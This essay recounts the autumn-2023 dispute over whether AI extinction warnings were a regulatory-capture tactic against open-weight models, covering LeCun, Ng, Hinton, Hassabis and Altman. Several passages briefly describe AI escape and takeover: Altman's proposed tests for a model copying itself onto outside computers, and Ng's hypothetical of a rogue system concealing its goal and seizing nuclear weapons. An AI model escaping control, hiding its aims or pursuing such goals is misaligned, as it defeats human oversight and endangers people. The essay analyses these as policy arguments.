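# The Late-2023 Dispute over Whether AI Extinction Warnings Were Meant to Kill Open-Source AI

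## The people, the terms and the policy dates of autumn 2023

In late October and early November 2023, some of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence argued in public about who gains from warnings that AI could kill everyone. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng said that large AI companies gained, because the warnings would bring strict rules that would hurt competitors who give their models away. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others answered that the danger was real and that many of the people warning about it had nothing to sell. Much of the exchange took place on X in the days around the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November.

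"Extinction risk" in this dispute means the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. The accusation about that risk had a strong and a weak version, which speakers often failed to distinguish. The strong charge is that companies invented the fear of extinction, or knowingly inflated it, to hurt competitors. The weak charge is that companies benefit from and exploit a fear that many people sincerely hold, perhaps including the companies' own leaders. Only the weak charge applies to a chief executive who sincerely fears AI and also welcomes a new law because it would hurt his rivals.

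### The people

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the work that made deep neural networks practical (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019). In autumn 2023, LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and a professor at New York University. Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and led Mila, an academic AI institute there. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, had quit Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI.

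Ng taught at Stanford. He had co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, in 2011 and later became chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese search company Baidu. He also co-founded the teaching companies Coursera and DeepLearning.AI. Sam Altman once sat in his machine-learning class, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

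Tegmark was a physicist and machine-learning researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Earlier in 2023 he and Elon Musk had led an open letter calling for a moratorium on training larger language models, as Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes.

The "lab heads" are the three chief executives LeCun accused by name: Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. All three companies sold access to their strongest models, which they kept on their own servers.

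Most of these people knew each other well. VentureBeat pointed out that a year earlier LeCun and Hinton had both defended deep learning against critics who said it had hit a wall. During the dispute, Ng posted a photograph of himself at Hinton's retirement party.

### Open-weight models

A trained language model is in practice a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In 2023 most speakers called such models "open source".

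The main example was Llama 2, which Meta (2023) announced on 18 July as an open-source model, free for research and commercial use. But Fortune (2023) found a clause in the licence requiring any company with 700 million or more monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which seemed to shut out a few social media rivals such as Snapchat. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of work. Meta had opened its model to students, start-ups and most companies but kept restrictions on its biggest competitors, so the open-source side of the dispute had commercial interests too.

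In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that OpenAI, by contrast, gave the weights of its most powerful models only to its partner Microsoft. He said the company kept the models on its own service to protect its intellectual property and to watch for misuse and act on it.

In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was unusually frank about why the company withheld its models' weights. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been plainly wrong to favour open release, because sufficiently powerful AI would make it a bad idea, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". This admits a commercial motive for OpenAI's decision about its own weights, but leaves open what OpenAI wanted the law to do about other developers' weights.

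### Regulatory capture, licensing and compute thresholds

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry, or its largest firms, shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public. The economist George Stigler, who won the Nobel prize in 1982, thought that an industry normally acquires its regulation and then mostly profits from it.

Capture usually works through the cost of compliance. Lawyers, audits and safety tests may cost a company of twenty people nearly as much as they cost a company of twenty thousand, so a rule that an established firm barely notices can keep a newcomer out of the market. This can happen even if the officials who wrote the rule meant well and the harm it addresses is real, so evidence of capture does not by itself show that a danger is fake.

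The dispute centred on licensing laws, which require a developer to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. Ordinary liability applies after someone has been harmed and sues. Supporters of licensing saw a particular need for control beforehand with open weights, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

Such a law has to say which models it covers. Most proposals aimed at frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. One way to identify them is a compute threshold, which applies the legal duty to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. This is convenient for a regulator because a developer can calculate the amount before training starts. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger, and a poor one if better algorithms later produce the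 same abilities with less of it.

### Altman in the Senate, May 2023

The case against the companies relied heavily on one hearing, held on 16 May 2023, at which Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of contemporary AI, testified alongside him. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a rush transcript the same day.

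Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards built on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency. When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him on the licences, he said they were meant for future systems developed on the way to artificial general intelligence, not for existing models.

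Senator Jon Ossoff then asked where to draw the line. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest answer, though maybe not the best, and would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the line by capabilities, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, or could help create novel biological agents. He said he did not want to stop start-ups, individual researchers or the open-source community from working below that line.

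Altman repeated this when Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of an agency. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that it would be a mistake to impose a burden that OpenAI could carry but a smaller company could not. He added that smaller developers would still have to comply with some things, because a smaller model can also do great harm. Marcus spoke next and said the other obvious peril was regulatory capture, in which rules accomplish little except to "keep out the little players". He also said that he agreed with everything Altman had just said. The accusation made in autumn 2023 was therefore already on the Senate record in May, when Marcus, who favoured licensing, warned about how licensing could go wrong.

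Parts of the testimony look like an attempt at regulatory capture. When Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of power in a few companies, Altman saw benefits as well as danger, since fewer leading developers would be easier to watch. That answer would suit a company in OpenAI's position. But Altman also asked for the burden to fall on his own company first, and he told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI. The industry witnesses also disagreed with each other. Montgomery, from a much older and larger company, argued against a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. The promise to spare open source is harder to judge, because it applied only below the capability line, and nobody at the hearing said where that line would be.

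### The one-sentence statement

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which became the subject of the dispute. The statement says the world should treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. It does not propose a law or mention licences or open models.

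Hinton and Bengio top the list of signatories, which also includes all three lab heads and executives from Microsoft and Google. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that no leader from Meta signed. The other signatories make it hard to see the statement as the work of AI companies alone. They include Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics and nuclear technology. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, a company known for releasing its image models openly, also signed.

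Still, the timing was awkward for the lab heads. Within two weeks, Altman had asked Congress to require licences for AI and signed a warning that it could cause extinction. Several people soon suspected that the two were connected.

### The accusation before October

Ng was at first more puzzled than accusing. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his newsletter's readers in early June, Ng (2023) wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but could not see how AI would lead to extinction, and he promised to seek out people who could explain it. He also passed on an argument from the journalist Matteo Wong that time regulators spend on far-fetched dangers is time they do not spend on privacy, transparency or antitrust rules that would cost technology companies money. This is nearly the opposite of the October charge, which was that extinction talk helps companies obtain regulation rather than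 escape it. Both claims can be true if companies want one kind of rule and fear another, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

On 22 June, Tegmark and Bengio argued at the Munk Debate, part of a public debating series in Toronto, that AI research and development poses an existential threat; LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against them, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. A blogger who sided with Tegmark and Bengio gave a detailed account in *Munk AI debate*. He reported that LeCun expected researchers to solve the safety problem while building the technology, and that Mitchell called talk of extinction a dangerous distraction from present harms such as misinformation and bias. He also listed five ways in which the two sides talked past each other, such as shifting from whether the risk exists to what governments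 should do about it. None of the five concerned anyone's financial interests, and the argument about motives mostly took place outside the debate.

Much of it came from investors. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned of chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel protected from start-ups and open source. In September Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, gave a talk on regulatory capture at a technology conference in Los Angeles and had the audience shout that regulation is the friend of the incumbent. His main example was Tropos Networks, which Benchmark had backed. Gurley said many mayors wanted its equipment for free city wi-fi until Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to push protective bills through the Pennsylvania legislature. He then accused the leading AI companies of spreading a negative message about open source "precisely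 because they know it's their biggest threat". This comes close to the strong charge. The Tropos story shows that incumbents lobby for protection, but it isn't evidence of what Altman or anyone else believed about AI. Mollman also noted that venture capitalists stand to gain if the start-ups they fund can challenge the leaders.

LeCun brought the argument into the dispute among AI researchers when he told the *Financial Times* in October, before the Bletchley summit, that regulating AI research and development could lead to regulatory capture under the guise of safety. He called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "preposterous". The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" in leading companies, which claimed that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely.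 This accusation differs from Gurley's because people with a superiority complex believe what they say about themselves, so the companies LeCun criticized may have been sincere.

### The dates

The main events then fell within about three weeks, and press reports from those days can mislead about their order. VentureBeat, for instance, placed Ng's second newsletter letter on the same day as Hinton's reply to him, but the issue, The Batch (2023), is dated 25 October. In the letter, Ng reported on the conversations he had promised in June. The newspaper interview that started his argument with Hinton came several days later.

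| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October | Hinton, Bengio and 22 others publish a policy paper on managing the risks of advanced AI |
| 25 October | Ng's letter on exaggerated fears of extinction appears in his newsletter |
| 29 October | Tegmark and LeCun argue on X over the lab heads and their lobbying |
| 30 October | The *Australian Financial Review* publishes its interview with Ng |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
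| 31 October | Hinton answers Ng and LeCun on X |
| 1–2 November | The British government hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| Mid-November | France, Germany and Italy resist binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act |

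## LeCun's charge that lab heads were lobbying to capture regulation

On 29 October 2023, Tegmark challenged LeCun in a post on X that DailyAI reproduced, writing, "Yann, I'd love to hear you make arguments rather than acronyms." He thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for realizing that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments for extinction risk. He credited those arguments to Alan Turing, Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

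Tegmark had complained of corporate lobbying against the warnings, presumably with Meta in mind, though he named no company. LeCun replied at length the same day. He opened by writing that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, whom Tegmark had listed last, in that order, "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment". He said they were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", and accused Tegmark and the scientists only of giving them ammunition.

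The lobbying charge in this post was therefore partly a retort, which may be why LeCun gave so little evidence for it. He had made a calmer version of the charge in an interview with the Financial Times, which PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* dates to 19 October. In the interview he criticized leading companies in general, but in the post ten days later he accused three people by name.

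Press reports disagree about one of the people LeCun named. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* lists Altman, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sutskever, but the third name should be Amodei. *Regulate Us!*, a forum thread about Altman's Senate hearing, includes the full text of the post with Amodei's name, and Tangermann quotes the same sentence with Amodei in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. The Decoder's error puts two of the three men at OpenAI, when LeCun was accusing the heads of three rival companies.

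### From lobbying to control of what people read

LeCun's argument, pieced together from his post and the earlier interview, is that lab heads lobby governments, and fear of extinction makes legislators receptive. The legislators then regulate research and development as well as finished products, so developing open models becomes illegal or too expensive. In the end, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China own the AI systems through which everyone else reads and learns.

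LeCun cited no meeting, bill or sum of money as evidence of the lobbying itself, though some evidence was already public. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Altman had asked for a licensing agency, and Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI has Stopped Caring about Open AI Altogether* interpreted his request as probably an attempt to drive away competitors. On 24 May, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three men LeCun later named, to discuss "the right approach to governance", in the words of the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). They also discussed existential threats, disinformation and national security, according to Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together*. Six days later, all three signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which had more than 350 signatories according to The New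 York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

The three men had access to a head of government and used some of it to talk about extinction, so "lobbying" is a fair word, at least in the loose sense of trying to influence policy. But "capture" requires some sign that the companies asked for rules that would serve them at the public's expense, and the published accounts of the May meeting contain no such request. Fox Business reported that the group talked about safety measures, voluntary steps the labs were considering, and ways for countries to work together on regulation. The meeting wasn't secret either, since the British government announced it the same day and issued a joint statement with the companies.

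LeCun's wording also suggested that only the other side lobbied. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) described technology leaders in both camps lobbying hard for rules that would favour them. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had formed an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. On 5 December, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance to argue for open development, with Dell, Sony, Intel and several universities among its members. Chris Padilla, who ran IBM's government affairs team, told O'Brien that raising fears about open source was a "classic regulatory capture approach". He compared it to Microsoft's old opposition to open programs that competed with Windows and Office. Unlike LeCun, Padilla pointed to a precedent, but he was a lobbyist for a competitor, and Microsoft's behaviour over Windows is weak evidence about Hassabis or Amodei.

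The next step in LeCun's argument was that fear persuades legislators. He wrote only of what would happen "if your fear-mongering campaigns succeed" and named no politician whose mind the warnings had changed. The best evidence for this step came instead from Tegmark, who had just thanked two political leaders for taking extinction seriously. Both men seem to have agreed that the warnings were reaching the top of government, but LeCun did not describe how a prime minister's worry would lead to a statute.

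LeCun objected to regulating AI research and development, but he was not against all rules. He listed "product regulations" among the forces he trusted to keep AI safe, along with democracy, market forces and people's creativity. He complained that Tegmark wrote about AI as though it were a natural phenomenon beyond human control, when individual people they both knew were making it and could choose to build the right things. Regulating their research, he argued, meant assuming that they and their employers were "incompetent, reckless, self-destructive, or evil".

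This is a weak argument. Governments inspect laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens without assuming that the staff are reckless, since competent and well-meaning people also have accidents. The argument also seems to conflict with the start of the same post, where LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture an industry. Those companies were presumably among the employers he vouched for. He could consistently hold both views if he trusted the companies to build safe systems but not to have power over everyone else's, though he didn't say this explicitly.

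LeCun had given the Financial Times a better reason to oppose regulation. He said that regulating leading-edge AI in 2023 would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, before anyone had invented such aircraft. If nobody knows what a dangerous AI system will look like, a rule written now may well restrict the wrong thing. This objection does not depend on regulatory capture, because a premature law could do the same damage even if every company had opposed it.

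LeCun then warned of a future in which open source is "regulated out of existence", and said that some people were lobbying for "a ban on open AI R&D". He did not identify the people or the proposal. He also left it unclear whether he expected legislators to prohibit open models outright or to impose costs that only large companies could pay. An outright ban could be checked in the text of a bill, but judging the costs would require an estimate of what a small developer would pay for tests, audits and lawyers, and LeCun gave no figures.

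LeCun also did not address Altman's proposed exemption for open-source developers working below a certain level of capability, though there was a reasonable case for distrusting it. The Decoder noted that Meta's Llama 2 was roughly as good as GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and that observers expected Llama 3 to match GPT-4. Altman's threshold was supposed to be well above GPT-4, so Llama 3 would still have been exempt at that level. But a company that keeps publishing the weights of better models will eventually exceed any fixed threshold and lose the exemption. LeCun's case would have been stronger if he had raised this specific objection to Altman's proposal.

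He cared most about the last step. If open source disappears, he wrote, a small number of companies will control AI platforms and with them "people's entire digital diet". He explained his reasoning more clearly in the Financial Times interview, where he predicted that AI assistants would replace search engines and that AI would mediate everyone's dealings with the digital world. Whoever trains the assistants would then have a lot of influence over what their users learn. In the post he added that AI systems would become the repository of all human knowledge and culture. He argued that people everywhere would have to contribute to it, much as they do to Wikipedia, which they can do only if the platform is open.

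The worry about assistants is plausible, but the comparison with Wikipedia does not quite work. Wikipedia's editors all change one shared text, whereas someone who downloads Llama 2 changes only their own copy, and Meta decides what goes into the next version. Open weights therefore do not by themselves produce a common body of knowledge that everyone has helped to write. They do allow many different assistants, including ones trained for languages and cultures that a Californian company might neglect, and that would be a real protection against a single company's point of view.

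LeCun used "inevitably" twice in the post, both times in a prediction that depended on an "if", so he claimed certainty only about where regulation would lead. That certainty still looks unearned, because he did not consider that a regulator might exempt open models or write different rules for them, or that control might concentrate anyway. In his report on the post, Tangermann observed that a shrinking number of AI companies were already emerging as early winners. None of the feared rules existed yet. If the cost of chips and data is enough to leave a few companies in charge, stopping the regulation would not prevent the outcome LeCun feared, although open models might still soften it.

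LeCun had forecast that if regulation killed open-source AI, Chinese companies would be part of a closed oligopoly. They have since become among the main suppliers of the kind of model he wanted to protect. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that virtually all the major Chinese AI companies released their models with open weights. This does not refute his forecast, because regulation has not killed open source.

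### Why LeCun feared concentration more than extinction

LeCun told Tegmark that control of AI by a few companies was something "you and I would identify as a catastrophe", and that this was what kept him up at night. He worried about it more than extinction because he thought it was likely and extinction was "preposterous", not because he thought a monopoly on information would be worse than everyone dying.

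The main reason he gave was that he expected powerful future AI systems to be designed to pursue objectives, including guardrails, or built-in limits on what the system may do. People would set both the objectives and the guardrails, so they would stay in control. The language models of 2023 instead produced text one small piece at a time, with no explicit objective to steer them, so he warned against drawing conclusions about future systems from these models' weaknesses.

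In the Financial Times interview he had added that human-level AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, and that a debate on existential risk was premature until someone had a design that could learn as well as a cat. He also denied that intelligence brings any desire to dominate, arguing that if the smartest humans wanted power, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. He thought a few bad laws would be enough to cause concentration, without any breakthrough.

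LeCun's ranking depends almost entirely on his confidence about control, and anyone who shares that confidence should probably share the ranking. But even if the chance of extinction were only one in a hundred, it would be hard to rank it below a monopoly, which a later government can break up. Altman had argued along these lines in June at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. He accepted that GPT-4 posed no such risk, but asked how sure anyone could be about a "GPT-9", and said that even a small chance of something really bad deserved attention.

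LeCun's argument about guardrails also assumes that designers can get a very capable system to keep to its objective in situations they never thought of, which his opponents doubted. A person can be good at writing down an objective without knowing how to do that. The Einstein example doesn't help his argument much either, because a system could cause a disaster by pursuing a badly chosen goal without any drive to dominate anyone.

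### Hassabis's answer

Hassabis responded on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, in an interview with CNBC's Arjun Kharpal. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he said. NBC Chicago carried CNBC's report under the title *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*.

He then divided the risks of AI into three groups. The first was near-term harm, such as misinformation, deepfakes and biased systems. The second was misuse, in which "bad actors" use general-purpose technology for purposes its makers never intended. He called this a question about "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems". The third was the longer-term risk from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any task a human can. The problem there was to keep the systems controllable, decide which values and goals to give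 them, and make sure they stick to those goals. LeCun had not addressed this problem in his argument about guardrails.

Hassabis also wanted to discuss regulation before such systems existed. "I don't think we want to be doing this on the eve" of dangerous things happening, he said. He thought AI would need international agreement on standards. When Kharpal asked whether DeepMind was open to working with China, he answered that "we have to talk to everyone at this stage". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, also told CNBC that it was important to include everybody in the conversation.

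CNBC reported much less from Hassabis on the charge of regulatory capture. It paraphrased his statement that DeepMind was not trying to achieve it, and quoted no explanation. The same report mentions that DeepMind was "closely informing" the British government on its approach to AI ahead of the summit, but includes nothing from Hassabis on what the company was telling ministers or whether it had asked for any rule that would restrict open models.

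Most of what he said in the interview answered a charge of insincerity. He gave reasons why a thoughtful person might worry about AI, and they are good reasons to believe that he did worry. But on 29 October LeCun had accused him of lobbying for rules that would hand control to a few companies, not of lying. Someone can lobby for such rules while sincerely believing AI is dangerous, so the interview left this weaker charge largely unanswered.

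In fairness to Hassabis, other people were also conflating the two charges. CNBC summarized LeCun as alleging that DeepMind was "pushing worries" about existential threats to control the debate over regulation, which does suggest bad faith. Mint's *DeepMind chief defends AI warning* (2023) described LeCun as complaining that leaders were needlessly hyping doomsday scenarios. On the day of the interview, LeCun joked on X that at least one big technology company was "not lying about AI existential risk", which implied that others were. He later qualified that remark, but Hassabis had some reason to think his own honesty was in question.

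Hassabis's second group of risks is the most revealing part of the interview for the dispute over open models. If the danger lies partly in who can get access to a system, then publishing its weights is an obvious worry, because it gives everyone access. Hassabis did not call for restrictions on open release, but his concern lends support to them. LeCun was right to suspect that the two men wanted different things from the law, though Hassabis gave a motive other than profit for what he wanted.

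Hassabis has since been much more open about the rules he would like. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Leading labs would at first volunteer their models for safety tests up to 30 days before release, and formal rules could follow once the tests had been shown to work. The industry would pay for the body, and people who fear capture would want to examine that arrangement first. They can at least examine it, whereas Hassabis made no proposal in the CNBC interview for LeCun to dispute.

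### Altman and Amodei

Press coverage of the exchange includes no direct reply to LeCun's post from Altman, Amodei, or a spokesperson for OpenAI or Anthropic, though Altman or Amodei may have replied somewhere less visible. Altman had already addressed the same accusation at the June event in San Francisco.

He was blunter than Hassabis, telling the audience that people could accuse OpenAI of attempting regulatory capture, "but I just think that's [a] transparently, intellectually dishonest response". He then outlined his Senate proposal again, with certification and audits for models far larger than any that existed, and little regulation for start-ups and open-source models below a "very high capability threshold".

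Calling the accusation dishonest does not refute it. Marcus had raised the danger of capture at the Senate hearing while sitting beside Altman and supporting his proposals, and nobody could sensibly call that dishonest. Altman's description of the rules is a better answer, and it addresses lobbying more directly than anything Hassabis said to CNBC, because a listener can compare it with what OpenAI later asked for. But Altman did not say where the threshold would be, who would set it, or what would happen to an open model that reached it.

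Altman partly agreed with LeCun about concentration of power. He said the world shouldn't trust him, and that with a technology this powerful "you should not trust one company and certainly not one person". By August 2026 he sounded even closer to LeCun. TechRadar reported that he worried about a few powerful players controlling AI and criticized people so nervous about the risks that they would trade away a lot of liberty for safety. In 2023 LeCun had treated Altman and Amodei as partners in a single lobbying effort, but by August 2026 Amodei had become one of the industry's most prominent advocates of government regulation. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had refused in July to endorse open-weight models.

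## Ng's charge that companies were creating the fear, and Hinton's answer

On Monday 30 October, the day after LeCun's post, the *Australian Financial Review* published an interview with Ng. LeCun had written mostly about what the lab heads' lobbying would lead to, while Ng talked about where the fear came from. He told the newspaper's John Davidson that large technology companies would rather not have to compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* and Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) both carry the same quotation.

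Ng called the fear "a weapon for lobbyists", who used it to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community. He mainly meant licensing laws. SiliconANGLE reported that he objected both to the idea that AI could wipe out humanity and to the idea that governments should impose burdensome licensing requirements. He said the two combined into the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI, which he thought would crush innovation.

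He also said that a "standard regulatory capture playbook" had played out in other industries and that he would hate to see it succeed in AI, according to 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder*. Press reports of the interview don't record which industries he meant. An investment blogger suggested hair-braiding in climateerinvest's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023), a repost of the Business Insider story, noting that even hair-braiders face licensing requirements and comparing the AI companies to people who pull up the ladder after climbing it. The example shows the limits of arguing from other industries. Almost nobody thinks bad braiding is a serious danger, so it is easy to see a braiding licence as protection for existing braiders, but Ng and his opponents disagreed about whether AI is a serious danger.

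Ng did not name the companies. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) noted this and listed some people who had warned about extinction: Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio. But Hinton and Bengio did not run technology companies, so they don't fit his description. OpenAI and Anthropic were hardly large companies at the time, although OpenAI had Microsoft as a partner. The description fits Google and Microsoft best. When the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, asked companies about licensing, a Microsoft spokesperson pointed to testimony in which its president, Brad Smith, backed licensing by an independent government body. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a tweet by Altman, who supported regulation for established companies working on powerful models but warned governments not to damage competition. Google and Anthropic did not comment.

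So at least one large company did want licences. That supports what Ng said about lobbying, but he had also said that companies were creating the fear because they wanted to avoid competition. This stronger charge needs different evidence, such as an internal memo or a former employee's account of executives talking up a danger they did not believe in. Press reports of the interview contain no such evidence. They quote Ng saying what the companies would like and what they were doing, linked only by the word "so".

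### How "lying" got into the headlines

Many people heard about the interview through the newspaper's even harsher headline, "Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger". Best of AI, a site that collects AI news, gives this headline in a 2023 entry of the same title. But none of the Ng quotes in Business Insider, 80 Level, SiliconANGLE or TechNewsWorld contains the word "lying". He may have used it in a part of the interview they didn't quote, but it looks more like an editor's summary of "creating fear".

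Business Insider almost certainly changed "lying" to "inflating fears" in its headline within about a day. Recruiting News Network's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are lying about the risks* (2023), a copy of the story dated 30 October, uses "lying". The copy that the investment blogger posted on 31 October and Business Insider's own Indian edition both use "inflating fears", and the rest of the headline is identical. Business Insider did not add a correction notice, and it left the first bullet point under the new headline unchanged: "Big Tech is lying about some AI risks to shut down competition".

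VentureBeat then put "lying" in quotation marks, as though Ng had said it. The rest of its sentence follows Business Insider's bullet points almost word for word, so the quotation probably came from there. LeCun was also responding to Ng's interview when he joked that at least one big company was not lying about existential risk. By the end of 31 October, "lying" was part of the argument, although nobody had clearly quoted Ng using the word.

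The difference matters because a liar has to disbelieve what he says. A company could create fear without lying, by advertising a danger its executives half believe in, or by repeating its most alarming estimates to politicians and keeping quiet about the rest. This would still be knowing exaggeration for commercial gain, so "inflating fears" is a fair summary of the interview, but "lying" goes further than Ng's reported words.

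### The letter of 25 October

Ng had been more careful in writing. Five days before the interview, his letter *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* appeared in a Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch, that discussed fears about AI. In it he reported on the conversations he had promised in June with people who were worried about AI. Some described a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon. Others thought AI might drive humans extinct by accident, as humans have unknowingly done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to saying that it could happen. He wrote that he could not prove it wouldn't, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to find humanity and destroy it.

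Ng did not doubt that many of the worried people were sincere, but he wrote that others had "a significant financial incentive to spread fear". He said that individuals could get attention, which could bring speaking fees, that nonprofit organisations could raise money "to combat the phantoms that they've conjured", and that legislators could attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies.

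This list doesn't include companies, but a paragraph later Ng wrote that some lobbyists for large companies were trying to convince policymakers that AI is dangerous enough to require licences for large models. He added that some of those companies would prefer not to compete with open source. He therefore accused only some lobbyists, and attributed the anti-competitive motive to only some of their employers. He described what the lobbyists were telling policymakers, but didn't say who started the fear or whether the companies believed it. This charge is weaker than the harshest accusation in the letter, about conjured phantoms, which Ng made against nonprofits. Nonprofits usually have no AI product to protect.

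As evidence of harm, Ng reported that some high school students taking courses designed by Kira Learning, an education company, had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to extinction and did not want to be part of that. He gave no numbers, so it's impossible to tell how common this was. He disclosed that Kira Learning was in the portfolio of AI Fund, the venture fund he runs. Ng therefore had a financial interest in students wanting to study AI, much like the interests he had listed for other people. That interest doesn't make the students' worries less real, and it is no reason to think Ng insincere. By the same standard, a speaker's fee or a nonprofit's fundraising shouldn't count for much against other people's sincerity.

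VentureBeat misdated this letter to 31 October and attributed to it a sentence beginning "My greatest fear for the future of AI", in which Ng worried that overhyped risks would let lobbyists get stifling regulations enacted. The sentence appears in neither the email nor the web edition of that issue of The Batch. Ng most likely wrote it in a social media post promoting the issue, although the post is hard to trace. The sentence's grammar ("lets tech lobbyists get enacted stifling regulations") suggests he typed it quickly. A bookmarking site's entry for the issue shows LeCun recommending it on X on 31 October, so the letter was circulating again that day, which may explain VentureBeat's error.

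The correct date shows that Ng wrote the cautious version of his charge first and made the strong one in an interview five days later, so he did not soften his position in response to Hinton. The change may reflect how people talk to reporters more than any new information.

### The statement to the Senate

Ng wrote about incentives again in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* for the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings in the US Senate. The statement is undated, but it mentions Biden's executive order of 30 October, so Ng finished it after that. He probably wrote it for the session on doomsday scenarios, which took place on 6 December according to the heading of the investor Martin Casado's statement (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

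Ng now listed large companies first, writing that they were interested in "hyping up fear to create regulations" that would "pull up the ladder" and lock in their market. Nonprofits and individuals followed, as in the letter, but he no longer included legislators, perhaps because he was now writing to them. His wording about companies falls somewhere between the letter and the interview. He described hype as a way to get regulation, but presented this as one of several incentives and again acknowledged that some worried people were sincere.

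The statement also includes an estimate of the risk, which the letter lacked. Ng broke a takeover by AI into three steps over a hundred years. He gave less than one chance in a thousand that one of the world's top systems would go wrong and pick a goal that involved wiping out humanity. He gave less than one in a hundred that other leading AI systems would fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it, and less than one in a hundred that the rogue system would gain the means, such as access to nuclear weapons. Multiplied together, the three figures give one in ten million, so Ng calculated that this cause would produce an extinction about once in a billion years.

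Ng said the example was hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. The main problem is that each probability has to assume the earlier steps have already happened. If a leading system has gone wrong and is concealing it, the chance that other systems miss it could be far higher than one in a hundred. Someone who gave the first step one chance in ten and each of the others one in two would get one in forty. The calculation mostly shows how much the result depends on the inputs, and Ng offered little evidence for his beyond the good behaviour of AI systems in 2023.

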